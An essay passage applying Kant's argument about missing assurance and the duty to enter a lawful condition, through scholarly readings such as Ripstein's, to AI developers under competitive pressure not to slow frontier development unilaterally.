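# Kant on missing assurance and the duty to establish law, applied to competing AI developers

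## The question and the Kantian terms it uses

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the pace of their work. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society may need the option to gain time, but that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development as a whole. As the technology news site The Decoder pointed out, the signatories want the ability to slow development but do not call for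 a pause.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 by the next, according to Fortune (2026). They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so some of the people who describe the pressure also influence how fast AI is developed. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in a comment beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever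 the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

These incentives explain why a company does not slow down alone, but they do not settle whether it should. People under heavy pressure to neglect a duty sometimes still have that duty, though sometimes the conduct of others releases them from it. Does a developer still owe restraint if its rivals will not hold back? If not, does it owe something else?

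The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) answered a parallel question about property with two connected claims. The first is that where no public law secures what people hold, nobody is obliged to leave others' holdings alone without assurance, meaning security that the others will do the same. The second is that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another must nevertheless leave that condition and set up public law together. Kant calls this principle the postulate of public right. Both claims use technical terms, several of which have slightly different meanings in ordinary speech.

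### The Doctrine of Right

Kant published the Doctrine of Right as a separate book in February 1797, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*. It is the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, followed by the Doctrine of Virtue. Twelve years earlier he had published a preparatory book on the categorical imperative, the demand that people act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone. The Doctrine of Right addresses the narrower subject of what people may do to one another and when one person may use force against another. Its first half, on private right, covers property, contracts and the household. The second half, on public right, covers the state, relations between states, and a law for humankind as a whole.

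W. Hastie translated the book into English in 1887, under the title *The Philosophy of Law*. Near the start, Kant limits right to the outward dealings of persons with each other. It covers what they choose to do, regardless of what they merely wish or what their purposes are. If someone buys goods to resell, for example, whether the buyer makes a profit does not affect whether the purchase was rightful. The basic principle is that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Scholars dispute whether this principle follows from the categorical imperative or stands on its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the terms have the same meaning on either reading.

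### Duties and rights

A **duty of right** is a duty owed to another person which may in principle be enforced. If you buy a bicycle from a neighbour and promise to pay on Friday, you have a duty of right to pay when Friday comes. Kant writes that a creditor's right to payment means that the creditor may have the debtor forced to pay, not that he may bring the debtor to feel that reason obliges him to pay. This force, Kant adds, is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's.

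Now suppose the neighbour falls ill and needs someone to do her shopping. Your duty to help her is a **duty of virtue**, a moral duty that nobody else may enforce. Kant's reason is that such duties concern the ends people adopt, and although someone could force you to carry her bags, they couldn't force you to make her welfare your end.

The words "in principle" matter because you still owe your neighbour the debt even if she has no way of making you pay, and paying it is not a kindness. Kant says that keeping a contractual promise is a duty of right even when no one can compel it, and that a person who keeps it then also shows virtue. He distinguishes right from virtue in several other ways too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions doubts about whether they all amount to one consistent distinction. Enforceability is the feature that matters for the question of restraint.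 The philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2009) makes it central in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book on Kant's legal and political thought, where he says that duties of right always concern claims that one person can enforce against another.

Kant uses an apple to explain the difference between innate and acquired right. If a stranger wrenches an apple out of your hand, he interferes with your body, so he wrongs you even if you never owned the apple. He violates your **innate right**, the right to freedom and bodily security that each person has without having to acquire it. If you leave the apple on a bench and the stranger eats it while you are away, he has not touched you, so he wrongs you only if the apple was still yours when you were not holding it. That requires an **acquired right**, a right to something outside your body.

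Kant recognizes only one innate right, freedom, which he defines as independence from the constraint of another's choice, so far as that independence can coexist with the same freedom for everyone. This right includes a kind of equality, since others cannot bind me to more than I can bind them to in return. Acquired rights cover physical things and what another person has promised by contract to do. Kant also includes rights over spouses, children and servants, a category that some of his contemporaries disputed. The distinction between innate and acquired rights matters here because the argument from missing assurance, as Ripstein reads it, applies only to acquired rights.

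Acquired rights themselves come in a weaker and a stronger form. At an open-air concert without numbered places you spread a blanket on the grass and go to buy a drink. Most people will leave the spot alone. If someone sits down on it, you can protest, but suppose that no organiser has made any rule about how large a blanket may be or how long it keeps a place. With a numbered ticket you could call a steward, who would settle the matter. The blanket resembles a **provisional right**, an acquired right claimed before public law exists to authorise, define and secure it, and the ticket resembles a **conclusive right**, which public law does secure. The likeness is loose, since concerts take place in countries that have courts. Kant has in mind land that people occupy before any common legal order exists. (Hastie's translation has "provisory" and "peremptory" for the two terms.)

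Kant calls provisional acquisition real acquisition, and he allows the holder to resist people who disturb his possession and refuse to enter a lawful order with him. But he holds the thing acquired only in expectation of public law, and the limits of his claim are imprecise. Kant says a claim to land reaches as far as the claimant can defend it, which on a coast means the range of a cannon.

### Who can bind whom

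When you claim a field, you declare that everyone else must keep off it, including people who have never met you. Kant asks how one person's decision can bind them. A **unilateral will** is one party's choice, which cannot by itself make law for others. The united will of all, acting through public institutions, can make law for everyone, and Kant calls it an **omnilateral will**.

Ripstein illustrates the difference with examples from the philosopher A. John Simmons. Simmons had argued that there is nothing strange about one person imposing obligations on everybody else, since we do it all the time when we occupy a public tennis court, register an invention at the patent office, or buy a rare stamp that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the stamp buyer gives the other collectors no new obligation. They already had to keep their hands off the stamp when the previous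 owner had it, and "only their hopes have been dashed". The patent does impose a new obligation, since competitors may no longer make the invention, but it does so because a public office has the power under public law to grant patents. Registering the invention with a friend would bind nobody. Similarly, other players have to wait for the tennis court because a public authority provides it and sets the rules for using it, and those rules do not allow a player to build a house there.

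So on this account, one person can bind everyone when exercising a power that everyone has conferred. Being in the majority does not confer that power. Even when everyone else together orders one man to give up what he holds, Kant calls their will unilateral because it leaves him out. The united will does not require a unanimous vote, however. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Kant's test is whether a whole people could possibly consent to a law. A law that gives one class hereditary privileges fails because people outside that class could not rationally agree to it. A fairly administered war tax can pass even if the actual citizens oppose the war.

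A **state of nature** is a condition in which people interact without common public law, courts and enforcement. In Kant's version, people can treat one another courteously, whereas earlier writers on the social contract, above all Thomas Hobbes, used the phrase for something close to savagery. For example, two neighbours in a place without any government might disagree about where one garden ends and the other begins. They are polite, they may trade vegetables, and each sincerely believes that the hedge stands on his own side, but nobody has the authority to decide. Kant writes that families and other forms of society can exist in a state of nature, and that its opposite is therefore not society but a civil order with public justice. Good character does not remove the need for such an order, because however well disposed people may be, each will do what seems right to him without deferring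 to the opinion of others.

In a **lawful condition**, public legislation, enforcement and courts bind everyone. Translators also call it the "rightful" or "civil" condition, and Hastie often writes "juridical state". The neighbours reach it when a land register, a court and officers who enforce the court's judgments cover both gardens. A private agreement would not be enough. Ripstein notes that people in a state of nature may well accept common rules and even procedures for settling disputes. But any member can withdraw when his purposes change, and nobody has a general entitlement to hold him to the rules. Ripstein compares such associations to alliances between states as Kant understood them, which any state may leave if it sees danger in staying.

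### Developers A and B, and the public

In a hypothetical case, two AI developers, A and B, have each planned a training run, the long computation in which a new model acquires its abilities. Each could delay its run by three months for safety work, such as testing its current model for dangerous behaviour or protecting the new one against theft. Neither controls the other. If A waits although B has no obligation to do the same, A practises **unilateral restraint**, a term that also covers limiting or withholding work. B may then use the three months to win A's customers. The third party is the public, who will live with whatever A and B build and are exposed to B's model even if A's is late.

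A therefore stands in two relations, one to a competitor and one to members of the public who are not competing with anybody. A can have different claims and duties in each. A's rights to its computer chips and under its supply contracts are acquired, while a member of the public's right to bodily safety is innate.

Kant wrote about land, debts and households, and Ripstein's chapter is about property and the authority of the state. Carrying their claims over to A and B is an inference, and each step of it needs its own defence. Four checks divide the work:

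1. Are A, B and the public in a state of nature with respect to AI development, or does common public law with courts and enforcement already govern what A and B do?
2. Which of A's safety duties depend on what B does, and which does A owe in any case?
3. Has B given A assurance that it will observe the same restraint as A?
4. Is A helping to build **enforceable governance**, meaning public rules on AI development with means of verification, enforcement and settling disputes?

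## Why Kant says restraint is not owed without assurance

Checking for assurance makes sense only if assurance affects what people owe one another, and often it doesn't. Being unsure whether a colleague would leave your bicycle alone doesn't entitle you to take hers. Kant would agree, so long as you both live in a country with police and courts that can recover a stolen bicycle. His argument is about people without such institutions. He makes it in §8 of the Doctrine of Right and returns to it in §42, where he moves from private right to public right.

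### The derivation in §8

Marta and Josef farm in a valley that has no government. She has cleared a field and sown barley, and he has planted an orchard across the stream. Neither of them pushed anybody off the land, and they agree exactly where each holding ends. These assumptions are generous, but they set aside the problems of how one person's claim can create duties for others and who settles disputes, as Ripstein does when he examines assurance.

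Applied to the farmers, Kant's reasoning goes like this:

1. When Marta says that the field is hers, she declares that everybody else must leave it alone, even while she is away. Nobody had that duty before.
2. By making the claim she concedes a like duty toward everybody else, so she must also keep out of Josef's orchard.
3. She concedes it because the duty rests on a universal rule about things outside people's bodies. She can't rely on the rule for her barley and drop it for his apples.
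4. She therefore has no duty to leave Josef's apples alone unless everyone else assures her that they will act on the same principle toward her barley.
5. One party's will cannot serve as a coercive law for everyone, since that would infringe the freedom that each person has under universal laws.
6. Only a will that binds everyone, which Kant describes as collective, common and powerful, can give everyone this assurance.
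7. People who live under public legislation with power behind it are in a lawful condition. So it is only there that something external can be Marta's or Josef's.

Few readers will object to the first three steps, but step 4 looks like a leap. If the rule is universal, it covers Josef as well as Marta, but that seems to show only that Josef has a duty too, not that Marta's duty lapses when she can't count on him to do his. A universal duty of kindness doesn't lapse for someone who lives among unkind people.

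Kant says that the assurance needs no separate legal act because it already belongs to the concept of an external duty of right. Such a duty comes from a universal rule, so it must be reciprocal. Reciprocity matters because someone may enforce a duty of right. Suppose Josef could rightfully chase Marta out of the orchard while nothing held him back from her barley. He could then bind her to more than she could bind him to, which would violate the equality that Kant includes in innate right. A one-sided duty of kindness, by contrast, gives no one power over anyone, because nobody may enforce it.

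Ripstein thinks the step also corrects a common picture of Kant, shared by the philosophers Bernard Williams and Isaiah Berlin, on which people must do what they would do in ideal circumstances, whatever their actual circumstances. Ripstein replies that, whether or not this picture fits Kant's ethics, it can't be true of duties of right, because §8 contains a duty that depends on how others act. Josef has no standing to make Marta do what she would owe him if the valley had a system of mutual limits.

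If the farmers exchanged promises, Josef's promise would not cover the drover who comes through twice a year, and step 4 mentions everyone else. Even between the two farmers, a right to have someone keep a contract is itself an acquired right, and Ripstein lists contractual obligations among those that need assurance. So it seems that if Josef promised to leave the barley alone, Marta would still need assurance that he would keep his promise.

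### What a public power adds

Steps 5 and 6 may seem to demand too much. Even countries with excellent courts have thieves, so if assurance meant certainty that nobody will interfere, no one would ever have it or owe restraint.

Ripstein argues that public enforcement assures people mainly by giving them a remedy. If someone takes your pen, you still have a right to it, and your claim to get it back is that same right. He compares this to a missed appointment, where someone who should have met you at noon and is running late still has to turn up at 12:15, for the same reason as before. If a court will restore the pen or its value, your right remains effective even after someone violates it. The remedy also deters violations, because a person who expects to hand back whatever he takes has little reason to take it. Ripstein treats this incentive as secondary and points out that it can't prevent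 every violation, since people also trespass by accident. A penalty won't deter a miner who unknowingly follows a coal seam under a neighbour's land, but the neighbour can still recover the coal.

On this account, assurance depends on whether Marta would have recourse if Josef didn't leave the barley alone, not on what she expects him to do. She might lack assurance even when she is fairly sure he will leave it alone, and in a country with courts she might have assurance even if she distrusted him thoroughly.

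### Nobody has to wait for bitter experience

In §42 Kant repeats, in nearly the same words, that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person offers matching security in return. For Kant, Marta may act before she has had "bitter experience" of what Josef is like, because nothing obliges anyone to "wait till he has suffered a loss before he becomes prudent". Kant says it is enough to look into oneself and notice the human inclination to play the master over others and to disregard their rights when one feels stronger or more cunning. He closes with a Latin maxim, which the legal scholars B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka translate as "Everyone is presumed bad until he has provided security to the contrary".

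One reading takes "bad" literally, so that the presumption is a judgment about what people are like. Ripstein reports that Byrd and Hruschka connect the maxim with the radical evil that Kant attributes to human beings in his book on religion. They also cite his lectures on natural law, where he approves a similar maxim of the jurist Thomasius. Kant says there that people would not need a civil state if one could take human nature to be just, and if everybody had the same insight into right and the same good will.

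Ripstein rejects this. He thinks the lectures do not give Kant's considered view, because the Doctrine of Right makes public law necessary "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". On his reading, Marta refuses to let what she owes depend on a guess about Josef's motives, and she presumes nothing about his character.

The choice between these readings matters in practice. If the presumption rests on human nature, forty years in which Josef never touched the barley should weaken it and might defeat it. On Ripstein's reading, those forty years would show that Josef is a good neighbour, but Marta's harvest would still depend on his choosing to remain one. Kant's remark about playing the master gives Byrd and Hruschka some support, since it is plainly about people. But he makes it to say that nobody has to collect evidence, and two sections later he denies that experience of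 violence is what makes public coercion necessary. Ripstein's reading fits the book better on the whole, though it gives that remark little role in Kant's argument.

### Ulpian's precepts and the trouble with yielding

So far the argument explains why Josef may not force Marta to keep out of the orchard. Ripstein goes further and explains what would be wrong with her yielding to him. He draws on three precepts of the Roman jurist Ulpian, who said that justice consists in living honourably, wronging no one and giving each what is his. Kant turns these into commands and concedes that he is reading more into them than a narrow interpretation would allow:

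- Be an honourable human being. Rightful honour consists in asserting one's worth in relation to others, and Kant puts it as "do not make yourself a mere means for others", but be an end for them as well.
- Do not wrong anyone, even if you have to avoid all society to manage it.
- If you cannot avoid others, enter into a society with them in which each can keep what is his.

The third departs furthest from Ulpian. Kant thought the original absurd if taken literally, because you can't give a person what he already has. You can only help bring about a condition in which he has it securely.

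In the valley, the first two commands conflict. To avoid wronging Josef, Marta should leave his apples alone. But if she does so while he remains free to take her barley, she lets him treat what is hers as available for his purposes, which violates rightful honour. She would be limiting herself on the basis of his particular choice rather than under a rule that limits them both. She can satisfy both commands only by following the third and entering a lawful condition with him, where her restraint no longer puts her at his disposal.

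In an example from Ripstein, Josef has trained guard dogs and weapons and Marta has neither. He can take what he likes from her, confident that she can't stop him or take anything in return. Giving in may be sensible for her, because a failed raid on the orchard would only add to her losses. Ripstein agrees, but argues that what she keeps then depends only on Josef's strength.

A sympathetic Marta might forgive Josef's thefts out of love for mankind, and Kant doesn't have to deny that such people exist. But nobody has a duty to be that sympathetic or to assume that others are. Ripstein similarly says that a virtuous person has no duty to act as though everyone else were equally virtuous.

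Someone might object that deferring to the police is as dishonourable as deferring to Josef's dogs, since people also give way to threats in lawful conditions, where fear of the courts keeps some of them honest. Ripstein answers that a public authority acts for everyone, so a person who restrains herself because of its laws doesn't become a means to any other private person's purposes. This answer depends on the claim that public institutions can act in everyone's name, a large claim that needs its own argument.

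### Why this is not Hobbes's argument

Thomas Hobbes considered a similar setting in *Leviathan* (1651), in which people make contracts with no power over them to enforce the terms. Suppose that Marta's barley ripens in August and Josef's apples in October, and that the two agree to help each other with the harvest. Josef has to work first. Once her barley is in, Marta has no reason to help him pick his apples. Josef expects this, so he stays at home in August, and both harvests suffer. Ripstein describes the Hobbesian problem as strategic. Nobody wants to perform and get nothing back, so without assurance nobody performs, and contracts become impossible in fact.

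He describes Kant's problem as moral. Nobody can rightfully compel a person to serve someone else's purposes merely because that other person says so. Making someone go first under a contract is one example, and making them leave the orchard alone only because Josef claims it is another.

Changing the example shows that either problem can arise without the other. If Marta has turned up every October for twenty years and cares a great deal about her reputation, Josef can expect her help, and Hobbes's problem mostly disappears. Kant's problem remains, at least as Ripstein understands it, because Marta's help still depends entirely on what she decides. Josef's fear in August also depends on the several days' work he could lose, and he would have nothing to fear if he risked nothing by going first. Kant's conclusion doesn't depend on how much a person gives up through restraint. Even if Marta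 dislikes apples and gives up nothing by staying out of the orchard, she still doesn't owe it to Josef as a matter of right. If the valley had a court, Josef may still worry that Marta will cheat him, perhaps with good reason, but he could no longer cite missing assurance as a ground for breaking his own side of the bargain.

### What the farmers hold in the meantime

After step 7, Kant concludes that something external can be the farmers' own only in a lawful condition, which seems to mean that they own nothing outside one. But he begins the next section, §9, by saying that there can be an external mine and thine in the state of nature, though only a provisional one.

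Kant has two reasons for keeping provisional right. First, he argues that a civil constitution secures what belongs to each person but doesn't decide in the first place what that is, so people must already have something for it to secure. Second, he argues in §44 that if the farmers had no mine and thine even provisionally, they would have no duties of right about such things, and therefore no duty to leave the state of nature. So provisional right has to be strong enough to give the farmers something to secure, but not so strong that they no longer need public law.

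Scholars disagree about how strong provisional property rights are. Rafeeq Hasan, in *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (2017), distinguishes weak from strong provisionality and rejects both. Suppose Marta goes away for a week and Josef plants turnips in a corner of her field while she is gone.

On the weak reading, Marta's claim to the field is already rightful and lacks only security. *Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* (2022) lists Paul Guyer, Byrd and Hruschka among the defenders of this reading, and quotes Guyer's description of a state that surveys boundaries and records deeds. If her claim is already rightful, Josef has wronged Marta. She may use force to protect the field, but only by making him join a state with her. When a land court opens, it should confirm her title. Vujeva likewise writes in *Kant on Provisional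 Property Rights and the Idea of General Will* that, on this reading, how people acquired things in the state of nature binds the later state.

On the strong reading, Marta wrongs others by claiming the field at all, since no one has authorised her to impose her will on them. *Kant's Hylomorphic Formulation of Right* cites Katrin Flikschuh as an example of this reading. She has written that such acquisition is "strictly speaking prohibited" until a state makes it possible. The court therefore has no prior titles to confirm. A legislature could redivide the valley, even if Marta lost most of her land, as long as the new arrangement respected everyone's equal freedom. Varden (2024), in *Kant on Property*, calls the two traditions "libertarian" and "liberal republican", and Vujeva applies these names to Hasan's weak and strong readings respectively.

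Hasan proposes a third reading, which he calls anticipatory. On this reading, Marta does not wrong Josef by claiming the field, but she claims it in anticipation of a condition in which one party can no longer settle alone who has the authority to make such claims. Her claim is like an application to an office that hasn't opened yet, and being first may help her. Tan (2025), in *What is provisional possession?*, distinguishes an empirical title, which comes from facts such as having arrived first, from a rational title, toward which provisional possession is a step.

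More recent discussion separates two questions that the labels "weak" and "strong" combine: whether Marta does wrong by claiming the field, and whether her claim gives Josef a duty to keep off it. The possible answers give four positions. Readers who bring Kant close to John Locke, for whom people own what they have laboured on before any state exists, say that she does no wrong and that Josef has the duty. Ripstein holds the opposite on both questions, that she does wrong and Josef has no such duty. Others, including Flikschuh, appeal to what Kant calls a permissive law. On their view, claiming the field would be wrong, but the law tolerates the wrong for the time being, so Josef still has the duty. Stone and Hasan (2022), in *What Is Provisional Right?*, defend the strangest combination, that Marta does no wrong and yet Josef owes her nothing. They hold that provisional right is not a special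 kind of right, and that the difficulty of making sense of it reveals the need for a state.

| Reading | Does Marta do wrong by claiming the field? | Must Josef keep off it while she is away? |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean (Byrd and Hruschka) | No | Yes |
| Strong, without a duty (Ripstein) | Yes | No |
| Permissive law (Flikschuh) | Yes, but the law tolerates it | Yes |
| Hegelian (Stone and Hasan) | No | No |

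Ripstein still allows Marta to defend a sack of barley in her arms as she would defend her body, because the sack is like Kant's apple in the hand. But if she comes home to find his turnips on a corner she wasn't occupying and drives him off it, she uses unilateral force, and he may resist.

Anyone who thinks Josef has a duty to stay off Marta's field must explain how that duty is compatible with the assurance clause, which seems to cancel it. Kant does speak of such a duty in §16, where he says that even before there is a civil condition, people have a duty to proceed by the principle of acquisition so long as they act with a view to establishing one. A possible answer is that the duty runs only one way, from those who refuse a common judge toward those who would accept one. In §9, the person who may resist interference is prepared to enter a lawful condition, and the people she may resist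 refuse to. Similarly, in §42 the people who do one another no wrong by feuding are those who intend to stay in the state of nature. If Marta has offered to take the matter to any fair court they can set up and Josef refuses, then he must stay off her field. Once he agrees, she must stop using force.

On this view Marta's readiness to go to court would itself count as a kind of assurance, though a weak one. Such an offer commits her to little while there is no court, and Josef can't know whether she means it. The best test is probably whether, when a quarrel starts, she proposes a judge before resorting to force and agrees if Josef proposes one. This reading accommodates more of what Kant wrote than the four positions in the table, but it leaves a major gap because Kant doesn't say who holds the disputed corner while both farmers are willing to go to court and haven't yet managed to create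 one.

Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible, so property cannot create a duty to submit to a state. If they are right, Kant's argument in §44 fails, and a Kantian would have to derive that duty directly from the right to freedom. Messina (2019), in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis*, argues by contrast that in a world like ours acquired rights are necessarily provisional, even after people have left the state of nature. Marta's title would then remain provisional after the land register opened, though Messina thinks less follows from this than earlier writers supposed.

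### Does the argument permit a first strike?

In §42, Kant says that a person may use coercion from the outset against someone whose nature alone threatens him. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he says that a man in the state of nature already injures me by being near me, even if he has done nothing, because his condition is lawless. Taken alone, these passages might seem to allow Marta to burn down the orchard tonight.

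In a corollary to §8, Kant says that if it must be possible to own external things, then a person may compel anyone with whom he comes into conflict over them to enter a civil constitution with him. Ripstein holds that this is all the farmers may force on each other. On this reading, Marta could perhaps drag Josef before an assembly of the valley, but she could not burn his trees, because that would not help to establish a court.

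On Ripstein's reading, Josef's body is off limits too, except in self-defence, because missing assurance suspends only duties about acquired rights. Kant's wording is looser. He says that people who intend to stay in the state of nature do each other no wrong when they feud, and feuds usually hurt people as well as property. Ripstein takes the remark to cover interference with each other's goods.

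Kant doesn't approve of the feud either. He says the same people "do wrong in the highest degree" by being willing to remain where nobody is secure against violence. He explains the distinction with a besieged fortress. If the attackers break the terms of surrender and mistreat the garrison as it marches out, they can't complain when someone treats them the same way on another occasion. But both sides have done serious wrong, because they take all validity away from the concept of right and hand everything over to violence.

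Smaller first strikes are still a problem. If Marta leaves her scythe in the field and Josef walks off with it, then on Ripstein's reading he has not wronged her in particular. The version that protects people who are ready for a common judge handles this case better, since Josef would wrong Marta if she had offered to submit their quarrels to a judge and he had refused. But in the valley Josef himself decides whether her offer was sincere, and he has a motive to say it wasn't because he wants the scythe. Kant's advice not to wait for bitter experience makes it easier for him to decide in his own favour. This is a weakness in the argument as a guide to action, and only a judge could remove it.

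### Forbidden, or merely not owed?

Suppose Marta wants to leave the apples alone even without assurance. Kant's wording in both §8 and §42 is that no one is obligated to refrain, which doesn't imply that anyone is obligated not to refrain. Ripstein, however, sometimes writes as though it does. He says that Marta has an obligation of right not to let others treat her as a mere means, and that rightful honour requires her not to hold back unless she has assurance. Elsewhere, discussing the same argument, he says that people may serve another's purposes if they wish, since each is free to decide with whom to cooperate, and that there may be reasons of virtue for accommodating claims nobody could enforce.

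One of Ripstein's footnotes partly reconciles these statements. He says that a person has the power to consent to what others do, but that adopting everyone else's purposes whenever they demand it is inconsistent with both rightful honour and virtue. Kant treats the general failure to stand on one's rights as a serious vice, servility. So Marta's reason for holding back matters. If she stays out of the orchard because she likes Josef, or because she hopes he will do the same for her, she has made her own decision. But if Josef announces that she may not take his apples while anyone may take her barley, and she accepts this as what she owes him, she violates the first of Ulpian's precepts.

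The conclusion of §8 needs only the weaker claim that Josef may not force on Marta a limit he doesn't accept for himself. That is enough to show that she owes him no restraint. She could still go first and keep out of his orchard for a season, to show him what a settled arrangement would be like. If she then changed her mind and picked his apples, he would have no complaint of right against her, unless perhaps he had offered in the meantime to put both holdings under a common judge.

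## Why Kant says people must enter a lawful condition

An offer to accept a common judge matters because Kant thinks both farmers have a duty to make such offers and to take them up. His postulate of public right, in §42, says that anyone who can't avoid living alongside others ought to "leave the state of nature and proceed with them into a rightful condition". A hermit without neighbours would have no such duty, but few people can live as hermits because the earth's surface is finite and people need land.

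Entering a lawful condition would not give Marta and Josef new duties about barley and apples. Kant says public right has the same matter as private right, and its laws concern only the form in which people associate. The farmers can already see that nobody should take what belongs to someone else, but they lack a way to make that a common rule, apply it and hold everyone to it.

### Two kinds of wrong

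Suppose Josef takes ten sacks of Marta's barley, and she takes all the fruit from his orchard in return. Kant says that such people do one another no wrong, but also that they do wrong in the highest degree. He explains in a note that the first claim is about what is materially wrong and the second about what is formally wrong.

On Ripstein's reading, Josef would commit a material wrong if he interfered with something Marta had a right to exclude him from. Without public law she has no such right over barley she isn't holding, so his raid does not wrong her. The formal wrong is to stay in a condition where nobody can have such rights. Staying there takes nothing in particular from Marta, and Josef couldn't make up for it by returning the sacks.

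Kant calls preferring the state of nature the highest degree of wrong, even when nobody has lost anything to which they had a right, because it rejects the conditions under which any rule protecting rights could bind. A thief in a country with courts, by comparison, breaks a rule that still binds him and that the owner can use to recover her goods. Paul Guyer points out in *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* (2025), a chapter in a volume edited by Martin Brecher and Philipp-Alexander Hirsch, that Kant had earlier used the same phrase about rebels. In a 1793 essay, Kant objects that anyone who adopts rebellion as a principle makes every rightful constitution insecure and brings on a lawlessness in which rights cease to have effect. The passage shows what he meant by the phrase, though many readers reject his conclusion that rebellion is always wrong.

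For Kant, the wrong is being *willing* to remain in a lawless condition. On a natural reading, then, Marta commits this wrong if she would rather her valley stayed without a government, but not merely by living there.

### Three defects and three institutions

Missing assurance is one of three defects that Ripstein finds in the state of nature. The other two concern how Marta acquired the field and where it ends.

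| Defect | In the valley | Institution that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral choice | Marta's claim gives a new duty to people who had no part in it | Legislature |
| Missing assurance | Nobody may enforce a claim to things left unattended, so nobody owes restraint | Executive |
| Indeterminate rights | No rule settles by itself where a particular boundary runs | Courts |

Kant divides acquisition into three stages. First Marta takes control of the land, then she gives a sign that she means to keep others off it, and finally a general will, which makes law for everyone, binds the others to respect her choice. She can complete the first two alone, but the third needs a legislature. Once a law allows anyone to acquire land in a certain way, she uses a power that public law gives her, as the inventor does at the patent office. The legislature also has to decide what counts as taking control,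 since the farmers can't work out by pure reason whether ploughing is enough or they need a fence.

Perhaps people in the valley have always treated a ploughed field as the plougher's own. Ripstein asks by what authority this custom binds someone who never took part in it, such as the drover. Any benefit to the drover would not supply that authority, because nobody may force a person into an arrangement merely because it benefits them. An old agreement among the farmers' grandparents would not supply it either, unless the grandparents had authority over their descendants. John Locke required people who take land to leave enough and as good for others. That makes the duty to respect their claims less burdensome, but it doesn't explain how one person could impose that duty on others.

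The executive answers the second defect by giving people a remedy when others violate their rights.

The third defect would remain even if the valley had good laws and honest officers. Suppose the law makes the stream the boundary, and a flood moves the stream. Someone must decide whether the boundary moves with the water or stays in the old bed. A further rule about floods might help, but someone would have to apply that rule too, and Ripstein notes that the series of rules would never end. At some point a person has to judge, and honest people judge differently. Some disputes do have clear answers; for example, a passer-by can't demand performance of a contract between two other people. Where the answer is open, a court has to supply a single one, because the strip can't belong to Josef in his judgment and to Marta in hers. The highest court can make mistakes, but its decision is final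 because it has authority to decide for everyone.

Indeterminacy also affects people's rights over their own bodies. Innate right doesn't depend on assurance, so Marta may always defend herself. But two travellers who meet on a dark road may each take the other for a robber, and without a court neither has to accept the other's view of who attacked whom. If one of them suffers a broken arm, he can't enforce a claim to damages, because damages consist of property and nobody in the state of nature has conclusive title to any. For this reason Ripstein says a state must also make law about injuries to persons, although Kant's argument for founding a state starts from acquired rights.

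All three institutions are necessary. If the farmers had laws and a court but no enforcement, Marta would accept rulings without assurance that Josef would accept them too. If they had a court and enforcement but no legislature, the officials would act on their own choice. If they had laws and enforcement but no court, nobody could settle the question of the strip. Montesquieu defended the separation of powers as a protection against abuse. On Ripstein's account, Kant has a more basic reason for it, that an enforcer unconstrained by law is one more person imposing his will, however well he behaves.

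### Why goodwill does not remove the defects

Generosity makes quarrels rarer, but Kant's argument doesn't depend on how often people quarrel. Suppose that after the flood Marta and Josef each urge the other to take the strip between the old stream bed and the new one. They won't fight over it, but if Josef takes it, they still don't know whether he is accepting a gift or keeping what was already his. Their heirs may need to know, and so may anyone who wants to buy the land. If the two happen to agree, Ripstein calls that a coincidence from the standpoint of right. Their generosity also gives them no authority over the drover.

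In his lectures on natural law, Kant tells people to give up seeking right by their own judgment about the law, judging their own cases, and using their own power to force others. In the state of nature, everyone keeps all three powers, whether they are kind or greedy.

Hanna (2017), in *Exiting the State and Debunking the State of Nature*, argues that this misses Kant's real position. He reads the Doctrine of Right as assuming that people are essentially selfish and need the state to protect them from one another, which contradicts Kant's ethics, where people can act from duty. He finds Kant's real politics in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), which he reads as an anarchist argument that people should leave the state and form a worldwide ethical community without coercion. Hanna also cites Rebecca Solnit's study of how people behaved after disasters in San Francisco,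 Halifax, Mexico City, New York and New Orleans. He argues that if people helped one another even once when the state was absent, human beings are not necessarily antagonistic.

That argument has little force against Ripstein's version, in which the defects of the state of nature remain even among people who love right. Neighbours who share blankets for two weeks after an earthquake have not yet had to decide who owns the land under a collapsed house. The argument would be a good one against anyone who derived the state from human selfishness, and the *Religion* does at one point describe the state of nature as a war of everyone against everyone. Hanna also cites Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, but this means that a state can work without good people and doesn't imply that there are none.

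The *Religion* also poses a difficulty for Hanna. In the passage he quotes at length, Kant says that people ought to leave lawless external freedom and enter a political state. Kant adds that the ethical community's constitution may contain nothing that contradicts its members' duties as citizens. So Kant seems to have wanted the ethical community in addition to the state.

### When only one party is willing

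Messina notes in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis* that nobody can bring about a lawful condition alone. If Marta wrote a code of laws and nailed it to the mill door, the code would only express her own unilateral will. It therefore seems strange to say that she has a duty to bring about a lawful condition when she can't.

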